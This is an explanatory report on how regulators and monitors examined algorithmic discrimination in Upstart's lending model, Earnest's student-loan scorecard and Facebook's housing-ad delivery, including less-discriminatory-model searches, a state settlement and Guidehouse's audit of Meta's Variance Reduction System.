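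The monitor first trained simpler models to predict borrowers' groups from Upstart's inputs. It scored them by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds more of a group's members and wrongly includes fewer other people. For race and ethnicity, guessing from population shares alone scored 0.434, and using all of Upstart's inputs raised this only to 0.495. The inputs raised the score much more for predicting whether a borrower was at least 62, from 0.062 to 0.557.

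The monitor then retrained Upstart's model separately on younger and older borrowers, with and without the inputs that revealed age. An input that only signals old age should be nearly useless when all the borrowers are old. Removing these inputs slightly reduced accuracy, which suggests that they carried other information about repayment. Upstart still agreed to limit how finely some of them, such as graduation year, could distinguish older applicants.

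The test is sensible, but it cannot rule out proxies. A machine-learning model can combine harmless inputs into an internal variable that tracks race, and the monitor had no way to check those combinations. BISG's errors also make race look harder to predict than it is. For sex, the score rose from 0.649 to 0.748, more than for race, and describing that increase as insubstantial was a judgement.

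### Retraining the model

Relman Colfax looked for a less discriminatory alternative by leaving out different sets of inputs and retraining the model. Upstart said its model had more than 1,500 variables, which allows more than 2¹⁵⁰⁰ combinations, too many to try them all. The team used optimization software to pick promising combinations. It also adjusted the model's hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. It recorded each retrained model's accuracy and the gaps between demographic groups. Demographic labels guided the search, but the resulting models did not use them to score anyone.

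A candidate model could not create a new gap below 0.90 for another group, significantly worsen an existing one, or predict one group's risk much less accurately. It also could not perform "meaningfully worse" than the existing model, and this condition caused the trouble.

Upstart measured accuracy by cross-validation. In the five-fold version, a developer splits past loans into five parts, trains the model on four and measures its errors on the fifth. The developer repeats this until each part has been used once for testing, then averages the five results.

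Here is an example with invented numbers. Lower error is better, and the ratio compares Black with white approval rates.

| | Errors on the five folds | Average error | Approval rates (Black / white) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 470, 490, 500, 510, 530 | 500 | 40% / 50% | 0.80 |
| Candidate A | 474, 496, 505, 514, 536 | 505 | 44% / 51% | 0.86 |
| Candidate B | 484, 506, 515, 523, 547 | 515 | 50% / 54% | 0.93 |

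Relman Colfax asked how much the existing model's average error might vary by chance. The model's results on the five folds have a standard deviation of about 22.4. Dividing by the square root of five gives a standard error of 10, so the average would fall between 490 and 510 about 68% of the time. Candidate A passes because its error of 505 is within that range, while Candidate B fails at 515, even though it narrows the gap more.

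Upstart compared the models fold by fold. Candidate A's errors are higher by 4, 6, 5, 4 and 6 points. The average difference is 5 points, with a standard error of about 0.45, so chance is a very poor explanation. By Upstart's method, candidate A is clearly less accurate, and it fails too.

The real search produced two candidates much like these. Relman Colfax calls them Model 2 and Model 4 in its third report (September 2022). The standard error of Upstart's model on five folds really was 10 points.

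| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models improved approval ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants, and Model 4 would have brought the ratio for every tested group to at least 0.90. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had already replaced the version under study. The monitor instead recommended the method for future updates rather than a specific model.

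### How much accuracy a lender must give up

Upstart rejected the monitor's test of accuracy, arguing that the method was statistically unsound and would make its models unacceptably worse. A bank might tolerate a small loss of accuracy, but Upstart sells predictions to lenders and investors, who can take their money elsewhere. The company normally wanted an improvement of at least one point before updating its model, so a loss of 4.8 points was not trivial by its own standards.

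Relman Colfax replied that a difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. An existing model has usually been tuned to maximize its score on the chosen measure, so most alternatives will score a little lower. If any measurable loss rules out an alternative, a lender can run elaborate searches for years and never change anything. In its final report (March 2024), the firm warned that such testing could become "window-dressing". It thought a court might well accept an alternative that served the business reasonably well even if it didn't perform identically, but conceded that a court could also side with Upstart.

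Upstart had the better statistical argument. Some folds are harder than others for both models, and that variation doesn't make a consistently worse candidate any better. The monitor's range also narrows as the number of folds grows, even though a lender's business needs don't change when it tests its model more thoroughly. With the 15 folds that Upstart used, the range would have been about 5 points instead of 10, and Model 2 would barely have passed.

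But Upstart's method also fails to show whether the loss matters to the business, which is the legal question. The evidence on that was mixed. In one experiment, the monitor trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a less discriminatory alternative on older loans. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This suggests that small differences in development can shrink once a model is in use, although the monitor had used some later data to choose the alternative's inputs. Model 2 also predicted default about as well as Upstart's model, which is reassuring for borrowers who might otherwise get loans they could not repay.

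The 3.6% fall in expected profit is the best evidence in Upstart's favor. But the calculation assumes that the existing model's predictions are correct, so it counts any different prediction from the alternative as an error. Relman Colfax had reason to doubt that assumption, because its tests suggested that Upstart's model overestimated defaults.

A more convincing limit would be the loss of performance that the lender already tolerates elsewhere. Some institutions let a model's performance drop by 5% before they rebuild it, and accept the same loss from a less discriminatory alternative. A lender cannot easily reject a model that would help Black applicants over a loss it accepts when its existing model ages.

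The parties never agreed, and the monitorship ended with the final report. Upstart had adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including a search for alternatives whenever a ratio falls below 0.90. It also developed a new search technique that uses a second model to look for disparities in the first and help reduce them. Because of the cost, it planned to use this technique on approval gaps mainly when the ratio was below 0.80. Upstart said the technique could reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

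The evidence supports the monitor's main findings that Black applicants faced an approval gap and that at least one promising alternative model existed. It does not show that Upstart broke the law, and Relman Colfax never said it had.

### The CFPB's own searches

A private monitor needs the company's consent, while the CFPB could examine lenders under its supervisory powers. The agency planned to have its examiners use open-source software to generate alternatives to lenders' credit scoring models, according to FindKnowDo's *CFPB Highlights Agency Efforts on Fair Lending in 2023*. *The FinReg Frontier*, a transcript from the law firm Troutman, describes a later series of examinations on the subject.

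The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), which describes selected examinations, reports that examiners found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white applicants at credit card lenders. According to Orrick's summary, the CFPB thought the way lenders had developed or used their models may have contributed to the gap. This is evidence that Upstart was not an isolated case. But a finding that models may have contributed is much weaker than a test of an alternative model with published accuracy figures, and it would not settle how much accuracy a lender must give up.

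The Bureau published this account on 17 January 2025, the Friday before the change of administration. In its 2026 rule, the Bureau denied that ECOA covers disparate impact, which removed the programme's main legal basis. Upstart had by then given up its no-action letter from the Bureau. According to the Bureau's announcement, Upstart had asked to end the letter early so that it could change its models.

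### What a failed search proves

Relman Colfax found a candidate. If it had found none, would that have shown that Upstart's model was as fair as an accurate model could be?

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) examines the limits of such searches. A model that does well on old data may fail on new applicants. If a developer already knows which of a thousand borrowers repaid, a rule that lists their names is perfectly accurate for those thousand but useless for the next applicant. A fair comparison needs held-out data, meaning records that played no part in building either model. Because nobody can be sure how a model will perform on future applicants, Laufer and colleagues argue that the definition of an alternative must include a standard of reasonableness as well as numerical criteria.

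Differences in repayment rates also limit how high the impact ratio can be without a loss of accuracy. Suppose that 80% of 1,000 white applicants and 60% of 1,000 Black applicants would repay. A perfect model would approve exactly those people, and its impact ratio would be 60/80, or 0.75. To reach 0.90 without refusing any good borrower, a model would have to approve 720 Black applicants, including 120 who would default. Those 120 mistakes among 2,000 applicants would reduce accuracy to 94%.

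This limit restricts only a model that is already close to perfect. If a lender's model is right 85% of the time, the arithmetic allows another model to be just as accurate with a ratio of 0.90, though whether anyone can build it depends on the data. Laufer and colleagues also identify computational limits on efficient searches, but they give evidence that both kinds of limit are weak in a formal sense. A lender therefore can't justify not searching by saying the problem is too hard in theory.

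A lender searching for a less discriminatory model needs to know when it may stop. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for putting a high-probability upper limit on how much further retraining could reduce the disparity. A simpler calculation shows the idea. Suppose a lender retrains its model 300 times with fresh random choices and never finds an acceptable alternative. If one retraining in a hundred would succeed, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The lender can therefore be fairly confident that the true success rate is below 1%.

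Such a result is useful, and a court could reasonably treat it as evidence of good faith, but it covers only the kind of retraining the lender tried. Relman Colfax's search used Upstart's existing inputs, concentrated on predicting default and left the pricing engine alone. The data it used, like any lender's records, could not show whether refused applicants would have repaid. Even if that search had failed, adding new information, such as the rent records in the earlier loan example, might have produced a suitable alternative.

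## Earnest: Massachusetts traces a disparity to one variable

Earnest Operations makes and refinances private student loans. On 10 July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced that the company would pay $2.5 million to settle allegations about how it approved and priced loans. Massachusetts alleged that one input, the default rate at an applicant's college, had put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, whereas the investigators of Apple Card and Upstart had measured the results of a whole lending process.

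The settlement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, contains the state's allegations, Earnest's denial of them and the changes Earnest agreed to make. The state had investigated Earnest's lending decisions and its targeted advertising. The settlement includes no allegation about the targeting or explanation of what prompted the investigation.

### What the Attorney General could demand

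Chapter 93A, the state's main consumer protection law, prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 6* allows an Attorney General who believes a company is breaking the law to question people under oath and examine any relevant documents. The company gets at least ten days' notice and can ask a judge to narrow the demand. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 7* caps the penalty for hiding or destroying records at $5,000, a trivial sum for a lender, but a judge can also order the company to comply and punish a refusal as contempt of court.

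The state does not need evidence of a disparity to start investigating. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held in *Exxon Mobil Corporation vs. Attorney General* (2018), a case about an oil company's statements on climate change, that the Attorney General need only believe that a company has broken the law, not have probable cause. A company that resists a demand for information has a heavy burden. Courts may allow broad demands, even expensive ones, when the company alone holds the information, as a lender does with its scoring rules.

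Legal privilege limits the power. Facebook had used lawyers to investigate how outside apps misused its users' data. In 2021 the same court held that the documents covered by five of the state's six requests counted as lawyers' preparation for litigation, according to Justia's *Attorney General v. Facebook, Inc*. Facebook could still have to disclose some factual information, as EPIC's *Massachusetts Supreme Court Rules Facebook Cannot Shield All Information on Apps* (2021) explains. A lender that tests its models under its lawyers' direction may therefore be able to withhold part of what it learns.

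The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office warned in its April 2024 *Attorney General Advisory on the Application of the Commonwealth's Consumer Protection* that the "claimed inscrutability" of AI systems does not exempt them from chapter 93A.

The Earnest settlement does not list the evidence, but its allegations show much of what investigators had seen. They knew which inputs the scoring model used, that the college default rate had its own subscore, and what day Earnest dropped it. They had Earnest's written policies, including a five-page list of factors for staff to consider. They had also read internal chat messages and compared several versions of the menu from which staff picked reasons for refusing a loan. Nothing in the settlement indicates that they ran the model.

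### How a college's average becomes an applicant's penalty

The US Department of Education calculates a Cohort Default Rate for each college, which measures how often the college's former students default on their loans. Earnest used this rate in its model for refinancing student loans until 13 September 2017. The settlement's definition of an artificial intelligence model covers any algorithmic tool for automated lending decisions. Earnest's model was a scorecard, in which people choose the inputs and how much each one counts, so an investigator can see how many points an applicant lost because of their college. That is much harder in a model like Upstart's, where the effect of one input can depend on many others.

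A group average can create a disparity even when every applicant is equally likely to repay. Suppose that at two colleges, North and South, 2% of graduates and 22% of dropouts default. At North, 90% of students graduate, so the college's default rate is 0.90 × 2% + 0.10 × 22%, or 4%. At South, only half graduate, so the rate is 12%. If a lender's scorecard deducts 5 points for each percentage point in the college's default rate, a North graduate loses 20 points and a South graduate loses 60, although each has a 2% chance of defaulting.

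Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black graduates apply. Before the deduction, scores are spread evenly from 600 to 700 in both groups and at both colleges. The lender approves anyone who has at least 620 points after the deduction, so North graduates need to start with at least 640, which 60% of them have, and South graduates need at least 680, which 20% have.

| | North graduates | Approved | South graduates | Approved | Total approved |
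|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 800 | 480 | 200 | 40 | 520 (52%) |
| Black | 400 | 240 | 600 | 120 | 360 (36%) |

The impact ratio is 36/52, or 0.69. Without the deduction, the lender would approve 80% of each group. The scorecard treats Black and white graduates of the same college alike, so this is not disparate treatment. The gap arises because the lender penalizes graduates for the record of their college's dropouts, and more of the Black applicants went to the college with many dropouts.

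The lender's best defence would be evidence that the college average adds information to what it already knows about its applicants. If South graduates defaulted 6% of the time and North graduates 2%, even with the same incomes and debts, the lender would have a business reason to consider the college. A challenger could reply that a default rate for graduates alone would serve that purpose better. With that rate, the lender would deduct 30 points at South and 10 at North, which would halve the difference between them.

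The settlement contains no analysis of this kind. The state alleged that Earnest's staff chose the variables at their discretion, with no firm procedure for checking whether those variables predicted default.

### How far the evidence goes

The allegation about the Cohort Default Rate is plausible and was not new. Gray, Hall and colleagues write in a law firm alert, *Disparate Impact Lives* (2025), that the variable had been a significant concern for the federal government and private plaintiffs until lenders adjusted their practices.

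But the settlement doesn't contain enough information to work out how much harm the variable did. It states that Black and Hispanic applicants were "more likely to be penalized than White applicants" and that this affected approvals and loan terms, but it gives no approval rates, average loss of points or number of applicants. It also doesn't explain how investigators knew applicants' race, which student lenders usually do not record. Confidentiality doesn't fully explain these gaps, because section 6 allows the Attorney General to disclose a company's information in court filings such as the settlement.

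Earnest's staff could also override the model on both approvals and prices until 2018. This covered the whole time the Cohort Default Rate was in use, so a low score alone never settled an application. To count the people who lost a loan because of the rate, an investigator would have to recalculate their scores and then estimate what the staff would have done. The settlement mentions no such calculation.

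No court examined any of this. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 5*, the Attorney General may accept a company's written promise to stop a practice instead of suing. Earnest signed such a promise to avoid the uncertainty of litigation. It might have had a good defence, because Chapter 93A has a four-year time limit for lawsuits and the company had dropped the variable almost eight years earlier. In the Exxon case, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that this limit does not stop the state from demanding older documents, so investigators could examine conduct that the state might no longer have been able to sue over.

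### The green-card rule and staff discretion

Until 30 June 2023, Earnest automatically rejected applicants who were neither US citizens nor green card holders (permanent residents). It rejected them before they had submitted a full application, without considering whether they could repay. The rule affected Massachusetts applicants for all three of Earnest's products: new student loans, refinancing and personal loans.

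The effect of the immigration-status rule is clear without a regression. Its legality is less clear, because credit law prohibits discrimination by national origin but Regulation B allowed lenders to consider immigration status. The state was correspondingly cautious, alleging that the rule had "created a risk of a disparate outcome" by national origin, whereas it alleged that the Cohort Default Rate had actually produced a disparate outcome by race.

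The allegations about overrides concern arbitrary decisions more than discrimination. Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any departure from the model's recommendation. In practice, the individual underwriters who assessed applications made these decisions themselves. Earnest had no written standard for exceptions and no practice for recording them. For example, an underwriter could give someone who worked at a top law firm a lower rate than the model recommended. In internal messages, staff worried that colleagues were misapplying adjustments and discussed individual underwriters' biases.

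The state found that some applicants with similar finances had received different outcomes. It did not allege that these differences followed race or sex. Without a record of who got an exception and why, it would have been hard to tell whether they did.

According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest designed its later model for new student loans at least partly to replicate its refinancing decisions. A model trained that way learns which applicants the lender used to favour, who may not be the ones who repaid. If the model has copied the effects of staff discretion, those effects continue after the lender ends that discretion.

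### Wrong reasons for refusal

When Earnest's employees refused a loan by hand, they chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Versions of the menu left out some of the educational inputs that could lead to a refusal, so employees picked another reason when the real one was missing. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically, which sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the scoring model had refused the applicant, without being able to see how it had reached that decision. Goldman Sachs, by contrast, could retrace its Apple Card decisions when New York's regulator asked.

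An investigator can prove much of this by comparing the menu of reasons with the list of inputs. The comparison does not show discrimination, because the lender used the same faulty menu for applicants of every race. But wrong reasons make discrimination harder to find. A woman refused because of her college might read that her income was too low, and she would not know to complain about the college. An analyst who counted refusals by their stated reasons would also miss the college's effect.

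This part of the case depends least on the dispute over disparate impact. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists no change in the 2026 rule to the duty to give accurate reasons for a refusal.

### Why failure to test is easier to prove

The state alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact, and had not tested particular inputs or checked its underwriters' decisions for fair lending problems. Earnest's policy required its compliance officer to receive a certificate that each new lending criterion complied with its fair lending rules, but the officer never received one.

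To prove that the Cohort Default Rate had an unlawful disparate impact, the state would need to know or estimate applicants' race and then work through every step of an impact case. It could prove that Earnest had not tested for impact by asking for the test results and questioning the staff under oath. Proving a failure to test works equally well for a simple scorecard and a model that nobody can interpret. Acting on that failure also removes a lender's incentive to avoid testing. If regulators act only on known disparities, a lender that tests its model creates evidence against itself, while one that doesn't test can claim ignorance.

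The charge of failing to test a model is easier to prove because it does not require showing that the model is unfair. But it is uncertain whether a court would find that failure unlawful. The test of unfairness quoted in the Exxon case includes substantial injury to consumers, which is hard to identify if the model turns out to treat everyone lawfully. The state also argued that customers reasonably expected the technology Earnest advertised to comply with the law. Massachusetts's 2024 advisory lists untested claims that a system is free from bias as deceptive, but the settlement does not quote Earnest making such a claim.

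The state alleged that Earnest violated ECOA each time it used the variable, and the settlement bans the Cohort Default Rate and school rank from all of Earnest's future models, whether or not the company tests them. The law firm article *No AI Law?* (Metrey, 2025) is therefore too reassuring for lenders when it says the state objected to the lack of testing and not to the use of the college data.

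### What the new records could show

The $2.5 million goes to the state, which can choose to pass some of it on to consumers. Earnest must abandon the green-card rule and test its models and automatic rejection rules every year. It must also run extra tests after certain events, such as a model update or a credible employee complaint. The company reviews its own compliance, with outside help if it wants, and reports to the Attorney General. It then sends annual reports for three years. The settlement does not require an independent monitor, set a maximum gap between groups or explicitly require Earnest to search for a less discriminatory alternative. But the state can demand raw data on Massachusetts consumers, and under section 5, evidence that Earnest broke its promises would be prima facie evidence that it violated chapter 93A.

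The record-keeping duties may matter more than the payment. Earnest must keep an inventory of its models and detailed data on each application, which would let a regulator answer questions the settlement leaves open.

| What Earnest must keep | What a regulator could find out |
|---|---|
| Each applicant's inputs and the model's prediction, plus the model's parameters | Who would have qualified if the model had ignored a particular input |
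| How Earnest used the prediction, its decision and the price | Whether staff overrides favoured one group |
| Late payments and defaults on each loan | Whether an input predicted repayment among people who got loans |
| The dates when Earnest used each model and rejection rule | Whether approvals changed after Earnest dropped an input |
| The data used to train each model | Whether a model learned from repayments or from old staff decisions |
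| Test results | When Earnest learned of a disparity |

With a scorecard, the regulator could use the records in the first row alone to recalculate every score without the Cohort Default Rate. A complex model would take more work, and the regulator might also need Earnest's software.

The required data do not include race or ethnicity, so an analyst would still have to estimate them, for example with BISG. Earnest must keep its documentation of each decision for only four years, which is also the time limit for lawsuits under chapter 93A. If that rule had applied in September 2017, when Earnest made its last decisions using the Cohort Default Rate, the company could have discarded the records of them in September 2021, nearly four years before the settlement.

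## Facebook housing ads: from HUD's complaint to an audited settlement

Landlords, estate agents and mortgage lenders advertise on Facebook, whose software decides which users see each ad. On 13 August 2018 a senior HUD official filed a complaint that this system violated the Fair Housing Act. After investigating, HUD charged Facebook on 28 March 2019 with discriminating by race, sex, disability and other protected characteristics. A charge requires only reasonable cause to believe that discrimination took place, and the case settled before a judge decided whether it had.

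The complaint followed two years of reporting by ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom. In 2016 its journalists reported that housing advertisers on Facebook could exclude users by race. In 2017 they found that advertisers still could, although Facebook had promised changes. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organization, sued Facebook in March 2018. Facebook initially told HUD that advertisers, not the company, were responsible for whom they targeted.

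### Targeting and delivery

That answer covered only half of the system. HUD's *Charge of Discrimination* distinguishes targeting, in which the advertiser chooses who may see an ad, from delivery, in which Facebook chooses which of those people see it.

Facebook's targeting tools gave advertisers a button to exclude men or women and a map on which they could draw a red line around areas to leave out. They also offered hundreds of thousands of attributes, including "foreigners", "moms of grade school kids" and an interest in service animals. An investigator can prove such options exist by opening an advertiser's account and looking at the menus.

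Delivery is much harder to see. Each time Facebook has room to show a user an ad, it holds an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for what each ad is worth:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Facebook's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose, with invented numbers and ignoring the quality score, that a landlord bids $2 per click and Facebook predicts that 3% of women and 2% of men would click. The ad is then worth 6 cents for a woman and 4 cents for a man. If a rival ad is worth 5 cents for everybody, the landlord's ad wins every auction for a woman and loses every auction for a man. No man sees the ad, even though the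 landlord excluded nobody and the predicted click rates differ by only one percentage point. Real auctions have many rivals, so the split is usually less extreme.

HUD alleged that Facebook considered sex and close proxies for other protected characteristics when it delivered ads, including the pages people visited, the apps they had and where they went during the day. Advertisers could not reach a broad audience, even if they wanted to, when the system predicted that some groups would ignore the ad. HUD also alleged that a housing ad could be seen by tens of thousands of users, nearly all of them men or nearly all of them women. It did not say how many such ads there were or work out how much of the imbalance came from delivery rather than from advertisers' own choices.

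### The data HUD did not get

A Facebook spokesperson told ProPublica that the company had declined to give HUD data on who was actually seeing ads because of privacy concerns. In Axios' *HUD files charges against Facebook over ad discrimination*, Facebook said talks broke down when HUD demanded sensitive information, such as user data, "without adequate safeguards". HUD's spokesman would not discuss the matter because both sides had to keep the negotiations confidential.

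Facebook also rejected the charge about delivery, saying "HUD had no evidence and finding that our AI systems discriminate against people." The company was partly right about the published evidence, since HUD's account of delivery cites Facebook's own help pages and tools and includes no measurements of who saw housing ads. But Facebook had refused to share the records that could have settled the question, so HUD's lack of measurements is weak evidence about whether the system discriminated.

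The privacy concern was reasonable if HUD wanted records of individual users, but a basic test of ad delivery doesn't need them. For each housing ad, HUD needed to know how many times it had been shown to men, women and each racial group, and how those numbers compared with the audience the advertiser had chosen. The company later gave an outside reviewer totals of this kind.

### Measuring delivery from outside

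Researchers found a way to study ad delivery without Facebook's internal records, using the breakdown of viewers by sex, age and region that Facebook gives every advertiser. According to Imana and colleagues, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) were the first to use paired ads to separate the effect of the platform's algorithm from the effect of the advertiser's choices.

The usual paired test changes the applicant, as the Student Borrower Protection Center did when it tested Upstart's model. With paired ads, researchers keep the audience the same and change the ad. They run two ads at the same time, with the same budget and targeting. If one goes mostly to men and the other mostly to women, neither the targeting nor the mix of people online that day can explain the difference.

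Facebook does not report the race of an ad's viewers, so the researchers infer it from region. They use North Carolina's public voter list, which includes race, and upload the details of Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from the others. Facebook matches these voters to accounts, and its regional breakdown of viewers then serves as a racial breakdown. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues repeated their experiments with the regions swapped, so that they would not mistake a difference between regions for a difference between races.

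They found that delivery was skewed by both sex and race. This is strong evidence that the algorithm itself skewed delivery even when the targeting was neutral, which Facebook had said HUD could not show. The finding does not establish how many real housing ads were affected, because only Facebook could count those. It also does not rule out Facebook's likely defence in a disparate-impact case, that showing people the ads they are most likely to click serves a business need. No court has had to weigh that defence against the harm to people who never learn that a flat is available.

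Facebook's parent company, by then called Meta, later conceded part of the argument. It acknowledged that even without targeting options, people's interests and activity could affect how ads reached different demographic groups (Meta, 2023).

### The settlement

Facebook chose to have the case heard in federal court. The government then had 30 days to sue, but the two sides agreed to suspend the deadline and negotiated for three years. On 21 June 2022 the government filed its lawsuit together with the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), which a federal judge in New York approved on 27 June. Meta denied any wrongdoing. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*.

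Meta promised not to offer housing advertisers any targeting option that described a protected characteristic or was closely related to one. It also stopped using Special Ad Audience, a tool that looked for users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, for housing ads. Facebook had introduced the tool under its 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, as a modified version of an older one. An outside audit by Sapiezynski and colleagues, cited by Imana and colleagues, found that demographic bias persisted in the modified version.

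To change ad delivery, Meta had to build a new system, the Variance Reduction System (VRS). After a housing ad starts running, the VRS repeatedly compares the people who have seen it with the people who were eligible to see it. It then raises or lowers the ad's bid for the next users. In the landlord's auction, multiplying the bid for men by 1.3 makes the ad worth 5.2 cents, enough to beat the rival's 5 cents. The VRS could also narrow the gap by multiplying the bid for women by 0.8. The ad would then be worth 4.8 cents and lose those auctions, so fewer women would see it, but the number of men who saw it would not rise.

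The part of the VRS that adjusts bids receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the imbalance, but not the user's sex or race. It can shift an ad towards an under-served group only if the summary contains information about who belongs to that group. The VRS therefore probably uses the same kind of proxies that HUD complained about to reduce the imbalance.

### Variance and coverage

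The settlement measures the gap between an ad's eligible and actual audiences with a number called variance, which is different from variance in statistics. To calculate it, one subtracts each group's share of the ad's impressions (individual displays of the ad to a user) from its share of the eligible audience, ignores any minus signs, adds up the differences and halves the total.

Suppose that the eligible audience is half men and half women, and that 40% of the impressions go to men and 60% to women. The variance is

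½ × (|0.50 − 0.40| + |0.50 − 0.60|) = 0.10, or 10%.

This means that a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience.

Coverage is the share of housing ads whose variance is no higher than a threshold of 10% or 5%. The Justice Department (2023) and Meta agreed on coverage targets that rose in three steps during 2023, with lower targets for race than for sex. Guidehouse, an outside consulting firm, checked the results every four months. The table combines figures from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and its third report, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), for ads with at least 300 impressions.

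| Share of ads with variance of | Target, January–April 2023 | Result | Target, September–December 2023 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less by sex | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 93.8% |
| 5% or less by sex | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 83.8% |
| 10% or less by estimated race | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 81.3% |
| 5% or less by estimated race | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 58.8% |

Meta met every target, and coverage improved over the year. By the end, it met the target for race only narrowly, with coverage of 81.3% against a target of 80.1%. Almost one housing ad in five still had a racial variance above 10%, which the settlement allowed.

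The thresholds also allow larger disparities than they appear to. In the example with a variance of 10%, men received 0.8 times their share of the impressions and women 1.2 times theirs. That ratio of 0.67 is well below the four-fifths threshold, yet the ad counts towards the looser target.

The problem is worse for small groups. Guidehouse tested Meta's calculations on an invented set of users, 9.97% of whom were Black. If an ad's eligible audience had that mix, no Black user saw the ad, and no other group was underrepresented, the ad's variance would be 9.97%, which is still within the limit. Nothing suggests that Meta's system delivered ads this way, but coverage figures could not rule it out. They also combine all the racial groups, so they do not show which group was underrepresented.

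A limit on each group's own shortfall would have closed this gap. The settlement could have required, for example, that every group receive at least 80% of its share of the impressions.

### What Guidehouse verified

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid its fees, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. The settlement required Meta to supply whatever information was necessary to check that it had met the targets, and the court could resolve disputes over what was necessary. This was a strong right to information, but the reviewer's job was only to check variance and coverage, not to look for discrimination in general.

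Meta gave Guidehouse one line of data per ad, containing the ad's impressions by sex and estimated race, the corresponding figures for the eligible audience, and Meta's calculation of the variance. Guidehouse received no records of individual users from the periods it reviewed and, as Imana and colleagues note, no information about costs.

Guidehouse used these totals to recalculate each ad's variance and the coverage for all the ads. Its coverage figures matched Meta's exactly. Because both applied the same formula to the same numbers, the match rules out little beyond mistakes in Meta's final arithmetic.

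In its other, more demanding check, Guidehouse invented users and ads and had Meta's system process them. Guidehouse then did the same calculations itself and compared the results. Meta used BISG to estimate users' race from their surnames and postcodes. For about 927,000 invented users a day, its count for each racial group differed from Guidehouse's by no more than about 0.02%. This comparison would have revealed a serious mistake in Meta's BISG program. The review also examined three of Meta's choices that could affect the results.

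Meta measured a sample of each housing ad's eligible audience, normally 6,000 users, instead of the whole audience. Guidehouse found that these samples had the same mix of sexes and races as random ones. Sampling tended to make coverage look slightly worse than it was. In the synthetic data, 61.3% of ads were within 5% on race when Guidehouse counted everyone eligible, and 58.3% when it used Meta's samples.

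Guidehouse's questions also led Meta to find a fault. In late 2023 only 73% of the real samples contained as many users as the system had requested, and an alarm meant to warn Meta about small samples had not gone off. Guidehouse pointed out that more than 99.7% of the samples still had at least 385 users, the usual minimum for estimating a percentage to within 5 points. That standard is lenient because one of the limits being tested is 5%. A sample of 6,000 would give a margin of error of about 1.3 points. For the samples below 385, Guidehouse estimated the largest effect the fault could have had on coverage, which was smaller than the margin by which Meta had met its targets.

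**Added noise.** Meta adds random numbers to its racial totals, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race from them. When Guidehouse had Meta process the same synthetic impressions 30 times, one ad's variance ranged from 1.6% to 10.8%, so the same ad could pass the stricter test or fail the looser one by chance.

Across many ads, noise tends to make Meta's results look worse. A perfectly balanced ad has a variance of zero, and noise can only raise it. In Guidehouse's first set of synthetic data, noise reduced the share of ads within 5% from 54.2% to 32.9%, because many of the synthetic ads were very close to the threshold. In the data for the 2024 report, the share fell only from 61.6% to 60.3%. Guidehouse also observed that more of Meta's real ads fell just below each threshold than just above it, so noise should move more ads above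 the threshold than below it. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because the real figures already contained noise.

**The BISG threshold.** BISG estimates the probability that a user belongs to each group, and Meta assigned a user to a group if that probability was at least 50%. A higher threshold makes the labels more reliable but leaves more users without one. When Guidehouse tried 60% on its synthetic data, without noise, the share of ads within 5% rose from 61.6% to 62.3%. In this test, Meta's choice of 50% did not make its results look better.

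Comparing two thresholds cannot show how often BISG gets people's race wrong. Mistaken labels usually make a real gap look smaller, as in the Apple Card example. Imana and colleagues warn that such errors may lead a platform to underestimate disparities in ad delivery.

"Verified" thus meant that Meta had applied the agreed formula correctly to its own totals, its methods worked on invented data, and known flaws were too small to change the result. Guidehouse could not check whether the totals matched what users had seen, because it had no individual records and placed no ads of its own. It also depended on Meta to identify which ads were for housing. Meta had to report the errors it found in samples of its own classifications, but an ad it missed altogether would not appear in the coverage figures.

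None of this suggests that Meta falsified its data, and the sampling fault shows that Guidehouse asked useful questions. But the reports are far from proof that Facebook had stopped discriminating.

### A test with real ads

Some ads would have had balanced audiences without the VRS, so meeting a coverage target does not prove that the VRS reduced variance. Imana and colleagues tested the effect directly by running ads with and without the VRS, using only the access any advertiser has.

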